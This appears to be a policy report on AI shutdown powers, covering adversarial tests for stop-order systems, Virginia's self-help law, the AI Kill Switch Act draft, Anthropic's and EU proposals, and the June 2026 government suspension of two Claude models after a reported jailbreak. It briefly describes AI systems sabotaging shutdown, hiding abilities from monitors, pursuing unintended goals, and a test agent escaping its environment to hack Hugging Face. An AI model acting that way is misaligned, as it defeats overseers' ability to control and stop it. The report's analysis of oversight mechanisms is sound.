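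An auditor could run these tests on spare machines with test keys:

- **Replay.** Resend last month's stop order, and send one hospital's order to another. Both copies should keep running.
- **Late delivery.** Hold back a stop order until it expires, then deliver it. The copy should ignore it.
- **Backup.** Stop a copy and restore its machine from an older backup. It should stay stopped.
- **Repeated signature.** Sign a global stop three times with one key. Every copy should reject it.
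- **Forbidden command.** Send a correctly signed message that tries to install a file. Nothing should happen.
- **Captured server.** Make one delivery server repeat old messages and switch another off. Copies should get the latest statement elsewhere.
- **Stolen online key.** Issue a statement with the highest possible counter. Staff should notice, replace the key and restore renewals within 72 hours.
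- **Shared login.** Give a tester full control of the vendor's staff login system. The tester should not be able to sign anything.
- **Many small orders.** Try to stop six customers with the duty officer's key, then send different lists to different copies. The copies should reject the long list, and the log should expose the conflicting ones.
- **Urgent order.** Call the holders without warning at 3 a.m. on a holiday. Record how long three signatures take.
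- **False mass stop.** Start one on 500 test copies. Count how many stop before staff notice and pause it.
- **Recovery.** Restore every test copy from the written procedure, with two holders absent and the main server off.
- **Override.** Use it twice in one incident, and once against an order that forbids it. Only the first use should work.

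## Who may order a shutdown, and under what rules

Signatures and logs can show that the right people approved a stop order, but not that the order was legal. American lawyers began arguing about whether such orders were legal in 1990, after a supplier switched off a customer's warehouse software during a payment dispute.

### Revlon v. Logisticon

Revlon, the cosmetics company, had hired Logisticon to write an inventory system for its warehouses. Logisticon was to deliver the system in stages and be paid for each. Revlon let Logisticon dial in to its computers to develop and test the software.

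*Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors* (Gitter, 1993) describes a dispute between Revlon and its software vendor, Logisticon. Revlon was unhappy with the first stage of the contract, and Logisticon's attempts to fix the problems did not help. Revlon said it would withhold part of the first payment and cancel the rest of the contract. Logisticon then dialled in and disabled the software, telling Revlon that its data was unharmed and that the software would work again once Revlon paid. The shutdown disrupted Revlon's two main distribution centres, closed operations for three days and delayed $20 million of deliveries.

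Revlon sued Logisticon in October 1990. They settled out of court on undisclosed terms, so no judge ruled on whether Logisticon had the right to disable Revlon's software remotely.

Logisticon called its action "self-help repossession". *Self-help* means enforcing your rights without going to court. A lender can often take back a car or a machine this way when the borrower stops paying, if nobody breaches the peace, for example by making threats or breaking into a locked building. Supporters say this saves court time and makes credit cheaper.

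Gitter doubted that the rule against breaching the peace would protect a software customer. The rule is meant to prevent violence, which is unlikely when the two sides never meet. A customer in Revlon's position had a better argument under federal computer crime law, which forbids people to exceed their authorised access. Revlon had given Logisticon access to develop software, not to disable it. Two agricultural dealers who had stopped paying for leased computers and software made a similar argument, but a federal court in Minnesota rejected it in 1991 because their contract allowed the supplier to deactivate the software.

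The traditional rules also left customers to bear their own lost earnings, on the theory that debtors bring such losses on themselves. That theory is weak when the two sides disagree about whether the software works. Nobody had yet decided whether Revlon owed the money, and each day its warehouses stayed closed increased the pressure on it to pay anyway.

### What Virginia allows

The 2002 version of the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) bans electronic self-help, but Virginia adopted an earlier version and has not amended its own section on the subject since 2001. Vendors there can therefore still disable software remotely, within the limits set by section 59.1-508.16 of the Code of Virginia, *Limitations on electronic self-help*.

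Suppose a Virginia hospital stops paying for its image sorter. The vendor can switch off the hospital's copy only if it follows these steps:

1. The hospital must have agreed separately to a term that allows remote shutdown. Accepting a licence that contains such a term is not enough.
2. The term must name a person at the hospital who will receive any warning, and give the hospital a simple way to change that person.
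3. The vendor must notify that person in writing, describe the alleged breach and say whom the hospital can contact about it.
4. The vendor must then wait 45 days from the day the person receives the notice.

In mass-market deals, which broadly means standard software that anyone can buy on standard terms, the section bans electronic self-help altogether.

A vendor that has followed every step is still barred from shutting down a program if it has reason to know that doing so will substantially harm public health or safety, or gravely harm the public interest in a way that substantially affects people outside the dispute. This rule would probably protect a program that moves brain-bleed cases to the front of the queue. The vendor would have to sue for its money and keep the program running in the meantime.

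If the vendor breaks these rules, the hospital can recover its direct losses. Even if the licence excludes consequential losses, such as income from cancelled scans, the hospital can recover those too if it warned the vendor during the 45 days about the damage it expected, if the vendor had reason to know of the danger to the public, or if the vendor never gave proper notice. The older rules did not require vendors to pay for the results of a wrongful shutdown.

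The hospital can also ask a court to block the shutdown in advance. The court must consider the request promptly. It weighs harm to the public, irreparable harm to either side, and who is likely to win the underlying dispute. The hospital can't sign away these protections before a breach occurs, but the two sides can agree to rule out remote shutdown.

The section applies when a vendor cancels a licence, not when a one-year licence expires. If the hospital has paid for part of a year and the vendor stops renewing the hospital's 72-hour leases in the fifth month because of an unpaid invoice, a court would probably treat the refusal as electronic self-help. The vendor's staff therefore need to record why they want to revoke a customer's access and, if the reason is money, keep renewing the leases during the notice period.

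The section has no exception for emergencies. If a vendor believes a customer is using its model to break into other companies' computers, it can ask a judge to stop the misuse, but it can't use electronic self-help before the 45 days have passed. The licence can't shorten that period.

### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, order a company to slow or stop an AI system in an emergency. U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13.

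The draft covers a company that meets all three of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers that system to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism".
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year.

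The draft exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A company that only publishes model weights for download probably falls outside the second condition, and a company that installs its model on a customer's own server might too. The draft therefore leaves out most of the copies that are hardest to stop.

The revenue condition could also delay coverage of new models. A model released in June 2026 would have no revenue from 2025, so if the department treated each new model as a separate system, the law would not cover it before January 2027. By then, its developer might already be preparing a successor. The department could avoid this delay by counting all of a company's versions together. It could also change the definitions in its yearly updates, the first of which would be due within 90 days of the law's passage.

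In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) suggested conditions that depend less on sales. The rules would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A developer that met the training and spending thresholds would be covered even if it had sold nothing.

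### What the company must be able to do

The department would have 90 days to write rules requiring each company to maintain four abilities:

- Stop the model from producing answers.
- Cut off users' access.
- Suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use.
- Shut the system down.

Suspending a pattern of use might mean blocking requests from hundreds of accounts that all ask about making the same toxin. Either the company or the department could identify the accounts or patterns, and the risk could be as minor as a breach of the company's terms of service.

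Under the draft, the department must also consider requiring companies to be able to make a graduated response by slowing a model down, restricting one of its functions, suspending it, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. It must consider, too, whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. If the hospital's image sorter ran on a hosted model with a new fault, switching to last month's version might protect patients better than a complete stop. But the developer would have to keep the earlier version ready, and the draft doesn't oblige the department to require that.

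CISA's voluntary standards would be due within 180 days, up to three months after the compulsory rules.

The draft doesn't require a company to secure its switch, nor does it specify how many people must approve a shutdown, who may hold the passwords, or how staff should check that an order came from the department. A developer that could stop every model with one administrator's password would meet the draft's shutdown requirement. CISA could recommend a safeguard like the three-of-five signatures described earlier, but companies could ignore a voluntary standard. Requiring companies to protect the switch would also partly answer critics, including two in the Washington Examiner, who argue that kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure.

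### Which incidents permit an order

The department could use its emergency power only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside red-teaming (simulated attacks that look for a system's flaws) or other structured testing. The draft lists four kinds:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
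- The system hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last kind could cover a lot, because it has no minimum level of harm. It might include a hospital's booking agent cancelling other patients' appointments against its instructions. The company's main protection is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

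In another respect the draft is narrow, because the incident must already have happened. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that the bill would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The draft mentions credible risk only in describing the graduated measures that companies might have to be able to take. If researchers found that a model would give anyone a working recipe for a nerve agent, the department would have to wait until people had died or the damage had reached $100 million, unless the case also fitted one of the other three descriptions.

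Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to two events from the summer of 2026, but neither clearly meets the draft's definition. In July an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent combined OpenAI's GPT with a model the company had not released. The draft excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

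The department might still argue that an agent attacking another company is no longer being red-teamed, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agent has left that environment. OpenAI could reply that the draft also excludes "other structured testing" without defining the term.

In the other event, the Commerce Department issued an order under export law in June that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The order followed a report that researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards, which does not clearly fit any of the four kinds of incident.

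### The order and the appeal

Suppose the Secretary of Homeland Security orders a company to shut down a model. The secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The company must comply and, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and telemetry, tell users as far as it can how the order affects them, and confirm to the department that it has carried out the order. Because the company keeps the weights, it could restore the model later. CISA would check compliance through an audit, an inspection or the telemetry, and the department would report to Congress.

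The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the department to reconsider, and the model stays off while the request is pending. The department then has five days to decide. If it hasn't answered by noon the following Monday, under the draft, the request counts as refused.

The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days of the order's date. The draft sets no deadline for the court to rule.

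The department therefore reviews its own decision first, and a model could be off for weeks before anyone independent looked at the evidence. Unlike a lease, the order has no end date and would last until the department or a court ended it.

Under the draft, only the company can use these appeals, not a hospital whose image sorter depends on the model. The draft also doesn't provide compensation if the order was a mistake.

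A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The department would first have to give the company notice and a chance to be heard, and would consider any good-faith efforts to comply. At the maximum rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from its model would lose a full year's revenue in 25 days. One that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine and still profit from keeping the model running. The department could ask the Attorney General to take such a company to court.

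The draft's reporting rules are looser. A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to tell the department, and a rogue agent could do a lot of damage in that time. The public might never see the report, because the draft exempts non-public information in it from freedom-of-information laws.

### Where the bill stands

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between November's election and the new Congress in January. Otherwise the bill expires and Lieu would have to reintroduce it. It might then have better prospects, because Democrats will control the House and on November 18 they elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking House post.

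The bill also has to compete with broader proposals. The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from adding their own obligations in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Lieu has said he would reject a federal bill that prevented states from setting stricter rules. According to a summary Trahan published in November, a revised version would let states keep more protective laws, but its text had not appeared by the end of the month.

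### Anthropic's alternative

In autumn 2026 Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. Under this draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge. The Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

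Anthropic's draft would let the government act earlier than the AI Kill Switch Act would, because an imminent risk would be enough, even if nobody had been hurt. But the department would have to win its case before the model stopped. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

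Under this draft, no other federal agency could suspend a model, and state legislatures and courts could not suspend one on the grounds of catastrophic risk. Hashim concluded that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. He also criticised its rules for letting evaluators certify themselves, but praised its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

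Many critics saw Anthropic's October draft bill as a company protecting itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that in June Anthropic had called for governments to be able to block or deter the deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with fines tied to worldwide revenue. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the critics that the October draft put the June proposal's ideas into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply and argues that it missed the central problem. Cimino also promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, whose wording he called "not precise enough".

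Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved. In August a federal court found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. If an official can shut down a model without a judge, a company that has angered the government has to trust that official's motives. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in making the government prove its case first, because a developer benefits from every extra day a model stays on sale.

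An American judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours and without hearing the other side. The order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Judges can act this fast because they rely on a preliminary view of the evidence. Settling every disputed question about a model's abilities first could take weeks.

### The European Commission's power

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission has had this power since August 2, 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the Act's requirements.

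The Act doesn't set a threshold of deaths or damage. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can begin a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. If a provider ignores a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

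This leaves more room for judgement than either American text. It also covers more models, because it is not limited to hosted ones. The provider could presumably challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force during the lawsuit unless the judges suspend it.

The word "recall" comes from laws on products such as cars and toys. The Act defines the recall of an AI system to include disabling its use, so a developer could recall a system by closing accounts or refusing leases. It could not recall published weights that people had already downloaded.

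### The argument over who decides

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act point to a gap in current law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that no law guarantees that developers of the most powerful models can shut them down. Connor Leahy of ControlAI said the government must be able to stop AI systems that threaten national security. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared shutdown controls to the brakes that let a car go fast, arguing that developers with good controls will win customers in riskier markets. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic suggests that some customers will not want shutdown controls, at least if the developer holds them.

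Lieu's office also cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is stronger evidence that voters want companies to be able to stop their models than that they want the Department of Homeland Security to decide when companies must do so.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu's draft names a decision-maker, four abilities and four kinds of incident, but their warning still applies because the draft doesn't define how serious a loss of control must be or limit how long a shutdown lasts.

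According to Small Wars Journal, Alan Rozenshtein wrote in June, before the bill existed, that the government had enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it, or by what standard. The AI Kill Switch Act would supply a standard for one department. It would leave the Commerce Department's export powers in place, so officials could still try to use those powers without a covered incident. Anthropic's draft would prevent this if the rewrite kept the clause barring other agencies.

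Factories have a clearer way to decide when to shut down. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, note that refineries and chemical plants have emergency shutdown systems as standard, which halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. Engineers can choose a measurable limit in advance, such as a maximum tank pressure. Because no sensor can detect whether a model is concealing an intention, an official would have to judge that, probably from incomplete logs and under pressure.

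Choosing the right official to order a shutdown is not enough if the company refuses to act. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither federal nor state authorities could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator. The authorities might not know where the system was running, and in two recent cases, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. The paper concludes that the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, and that current proposals focus too much on who should decide and too little on how to carry out the decision.

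A law could combine an official's speed with a judge's independence. The department could stop a model at once for seven days, after which the model could return unless a court had extended the order. The government would have to justify each extension. The law would also need to stop the department from issuing a new seven-day order on the same evidence. Hospitals and other users should be able to give evidence at the hearing, because the developer may not know how the shutdown affects them.

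### Why an emergency can't wait 45 days

| | Virginia's self-help law | AI Kill Switch Act, draft of July 13 | Anthropic's draft bill | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The vendor cancels a licence | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Commission finds a measure necessary and appropriate |
| Notice | 45 days | None before the order | Commerce must first go to court | No fixed period; a dialogue may come first |
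| Decision-maker | The vendor | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge | The European Commission |
| Review | A court can block the shutdown in advance | The department within five days, then the D.C. Circuit | The judge reviews the evidence before any order | The EU's courts, afterwards |
| Liability | A vendor that breaks the rules pays the customer's losses | A company that disobeys pays up to $20 million a day | Anthropic's June framework proposed fines tied to revenue | A provider that disobeys pays up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |

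In Virginia the vendor pays for a wrongful shutdown, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act and the EU's law penalize the company for a failed one. The threat of a fine would push a developer to obey even a doubtful order at once, though its customers would bear most of the harm from a mistake. A clause protecting companies from fines during the hour or two it takes to confirm an order would reduce that pressure.

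The 45-day notice suits a payment dispute because the vendor risks only money by waiting. If the hospital's licence costs $10,000 a month, the vendor risks about $15,000, which a court can later award it with interest. A wrongful shutdown, however, could delay a patient's treatment and cause an injury that no payment would reverse. The notice also gives the hospital time to pay, show that the vendor is mistaken or find another program.

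If a model is helping someone attack a power grid, the irreversible harm comes from waiting to shut it down. After 45 days the attack would be long over, and a hostile customer would have had plenty of time to hide a copy of the weights.

The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction for property in *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972). It ruled that people are normally entitled to a hearing before the state helps a creditor seize their goods, but that officials facing an urgent public danger, such as contaminated food, can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. Under Lieu's draft, no one outside the department would hold a hearing until the D.C. Circuit took up the case.

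## Carrying out a revocation: the June 2026 suspension of two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government for the first time used export law to make a developer withdraw AI models already in use. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for all users worldwide less than five hours after the written order arrived, and Fable 5 stayed offline for about 18 days.

### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to approved organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

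Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a *jailbreak*, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

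The times below come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and two Anthropic announcements, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date and Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Jassy tells officials about the jailbreak |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a source at the company |
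| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| June 26 | Commerce allows a list of vetted organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services |

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before providing either model to any destination worldwide "or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

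### Why everyone lost access

The order still allowed Americans in the United States to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that people sign up for an AI service with an email address and a form that doesn't ask their nationality. The service also sees the user's internet address, but a virtual private network can disguise it.

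Even an accurate location would not have been enough to determine whether the order covered a user, because it applied to anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including people living in the United States. It covered a Canadian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa, for example, but not a Canadian colleague with a green card.

Anthropic could have asked users to declare their status, but some would have lied. If 100 million foreign users had answered and one in a thousand had lied, 100,000 people would have kept access in breach of the order. Because criminal penalties were possible, the company chose the only measure certain to comply.

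During the suspension, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. That could help the company carry out a similar order more narrowly, but it would have to hold sensitive information about many people in case the government issued one.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence to export something. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce regularly sends these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

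American export law also covers some transfers within the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner there, the law treats this as an export, called a *deemed export*, to the person's home country. The legality of Lutnick's order therefore depends partly on whether answering someone's prompt "releases" the model.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things that Commerce might be able to control:

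- The weights fit export law best, but users of a hosted model never receive them.
- Some answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks.
- Access to the running model is the most doubtful. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

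Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion. Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The essay also questions Lutnick's reliance on a regulation that concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, whereas his order applied to foreigners from all countries.

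The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train an imitation on the answers. The essay compares this with ordinary software, whose source code a skilled programmer can sometimes work out from the finished program. The deemed-export rule still does not cover finished programs.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before a court had settled the question. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing over the order.

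### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" had found the jailbreak and that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. By his account, Amodei refused and the government reluctantly imposed the controls. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Sacks also denied that the controls were connected to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Another source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

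Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. In its tests, less capable models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic also disputed that officials had given it a fair chance to respond. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model, but a source at Anthropic said the 1 p.m. call included no details of the threat.

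Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the researchers had obtained ordinary help with defending software, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at defense. Her view carries weight because she read the report, but Anthropic chose her. The government did not publish its own evidence, so most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic's side.

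Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, agrees that there was no real jailbreak but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked. He argues that the government needs to be able to demand this for a good reason, and deserves some deference when it declares an emergency. A voluntary pause on Friday afternoon might have given both sides time to examine the report before anyone issued an order.

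### What customers lost

Legion's developers include Canadians working in Canada, who could no longer do their jobs, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", though it was trying to persuade a judge to act quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access while evaluating the models for safety.

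Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", as quoted in Defense One (2026). Their warning came three days after the shutdown, too early to measure any harm.

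Anthropic has warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

Suddenly withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years could do much more harm than this suspension did. The public had used Fable 5 for only three days, so most customers had had little time to build anything around it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

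### 1. Authenticate the order

A caller who demands a shutdown within 90 minutes and won't explain why could easily be an impostor. The developer's staff should call back on a number they already have and confirm that the official named in the order sent it and had the authority to send it. The developer and the government can exchange contacts and signing keys in advance so that this check takes minutes.

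Anthropic had been talking to officials before the letter came, which would have made a forgery harder to pass off. A US official later confirmed that Commerce had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It is not publicly known how Anthropic checked the letter that evening.

### 2. Fix its scope

Before switching anything off, staff should write down which models and users the order covers, where it applies, when it starts and what would end it. Lutnick's letter was clear about the models and users, but it applied "until further notice" and gave no reasons, so Anthropic could not tell from the letter what it had to fix.

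The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to solve the problem. A developer should therefore immediately request an exemption for its repair team. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees on June 26, but only for Mythos 5. Whether the restriction delayed the repair is unknown.

### 3. Choose the narrowest effective measure

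A few weeks before the shutdown, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off one telecommunications company's access to a Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it complied quickly. This was simple because the request applied to a customer Anthropic could find in its records.

The June 26 decision made Mythos 5 similarly easy to manage. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick allowed listed organisations and their foreign employees to use it. Anthropic then had to check only which organisation an account belonged to. The government could perhaps have started with such a list. It had already approved 111 organisations for Mythos access that spring, although Anthropic later upset officials by adding about 50 more.

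A list of organisations would not work for Fable 5, which Anthropic offered to hundreds of millions of people. The company instead trained a better *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but has not said when it was ready. Even if it had been ready on June 12, it would not have satisfied the order, which barred foreigners regardless of what they asked.

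*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes matching the response to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require a repair and closer monitoring, while an acute threat would justify an emergency order. A new agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim and 30 days to publish a written decision.

Both sides would still have to agree on how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scoring system. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it requires and how easily others could find it.

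### 4. Warn dependent users

Anthropic announced the shutdown and apologised, but CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, notes that customers had no transition period. About nine hours passed between the government's phone call and the loss of access. Anthropic could have warned customers with urgent work during that time, but this might have alarmed them about a shutdown it still hoped to prevent. It is unclear whether Anthropic contacted any of them privately.

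Users of a hosted model don't have the weights, so a warning does not help them make a copy. A warning could prompt someone who is misusing the model to hurry, though, so the developer might warn hospitals and other known customers first. The warning should specify which model will stop and when, what can replace it, and when to expect more news.

### 5. Move critical work elsewhere

Anthropic's customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. For someone using a chatbot, this may have meant choosing another model from a menu. A company that had built a suspended model into its own software would have had to change and retest that software.

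Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check their data-handling rules and promises to customers before switching models. A hospital should also test the replacement on old X-rays with known diagnoses. There are no public figures on how many of Anthropic's customers switched or how well the older model performed on their tasks.

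### 6. Confirm that every serving location has stopped

Anthropic provides Fable 5 through its own services and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. After a shutdown, a developer should send a test request through each route, including any resellers, and check for agents and queued jobs that are still running. Customers should check too, because Greenberg Traurig warns that a supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model under another name.

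Axios reports that users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., while the R Street Institute says the shutdown happened before midnight. Neither gives separate times for the three cloud companies, so it is unclear whether they all stopped at the same time.

### 7. Preserve the evidence

Anthropic required 30-day retention of customers' Fable data so that it could study jailbreaks. If it followed that schedule, it would have started deleting records from launch day on July 9. The suspension ended before then, but a developer should not rely on a suspension ending that soon. It should turn off automatic deletion as soon as an order arrives, and save the order, the relevant requests and the time of every action it takes.

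The developer should also ask for the government's evidence in writing. By the evening of June 12, Anthropic had received only verbal evidence and had to work out which report had led to the order. Neither side has made public which records it kept.

### 8. Restore access in stages

Selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. Fable 5 returned on July 1 through Anthropic's own services, with the cloud companies to follow. At first, subscribers on most plans could use only half of their weekly allowance for Fable 5. A gradual return like this gives staff a chance to catch a problem before it reaches everyone.

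Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks harmless programming requests more often and passes them to Opus 4.8. Customers should therefore repeat their tests, and McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, cautions businesses not to expect a simple return to normal. Luta Security objected that a model with such limits can be more dangerous than one with no guardrails, because it hinders defenders while attackers use other models.

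It is also unclear what persuaded the government to lift the controls. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and faster reports of jailbreaks, but Commerce has not said whether it required these promises. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the administration's approach as volatile. If an order stated the conditions for lifting it, the developer could start on the right repair and customers would have some idea of how long the suspension might last.

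### A cooperative developer and a hosted model

Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, and both models ran on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled, so nobody had to refuse a lease, send a stop order to a customer's machine or find a stolen copy. A hostile operator with the weights could have copied them many times in the nine hours after the phone call.

The case also provides little evidence of how fast the technical controls work. Anthropic spent much of those nine hours arguing with officials and deciding how to comply, and it has not said how long the shutdown itself took. No one had to deal with a forged order or a broken verification server.

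### What a customer should prepare

A customer should list every program that uses an AI model, including other companies' products that contain one. Some software switches to the newest model automatically, so a business using it could have become dependent on Fable 5 within days without deciding to. Choosing a fixed version for important work prevents this, provided that someone tests newer versions before the old one is retired.

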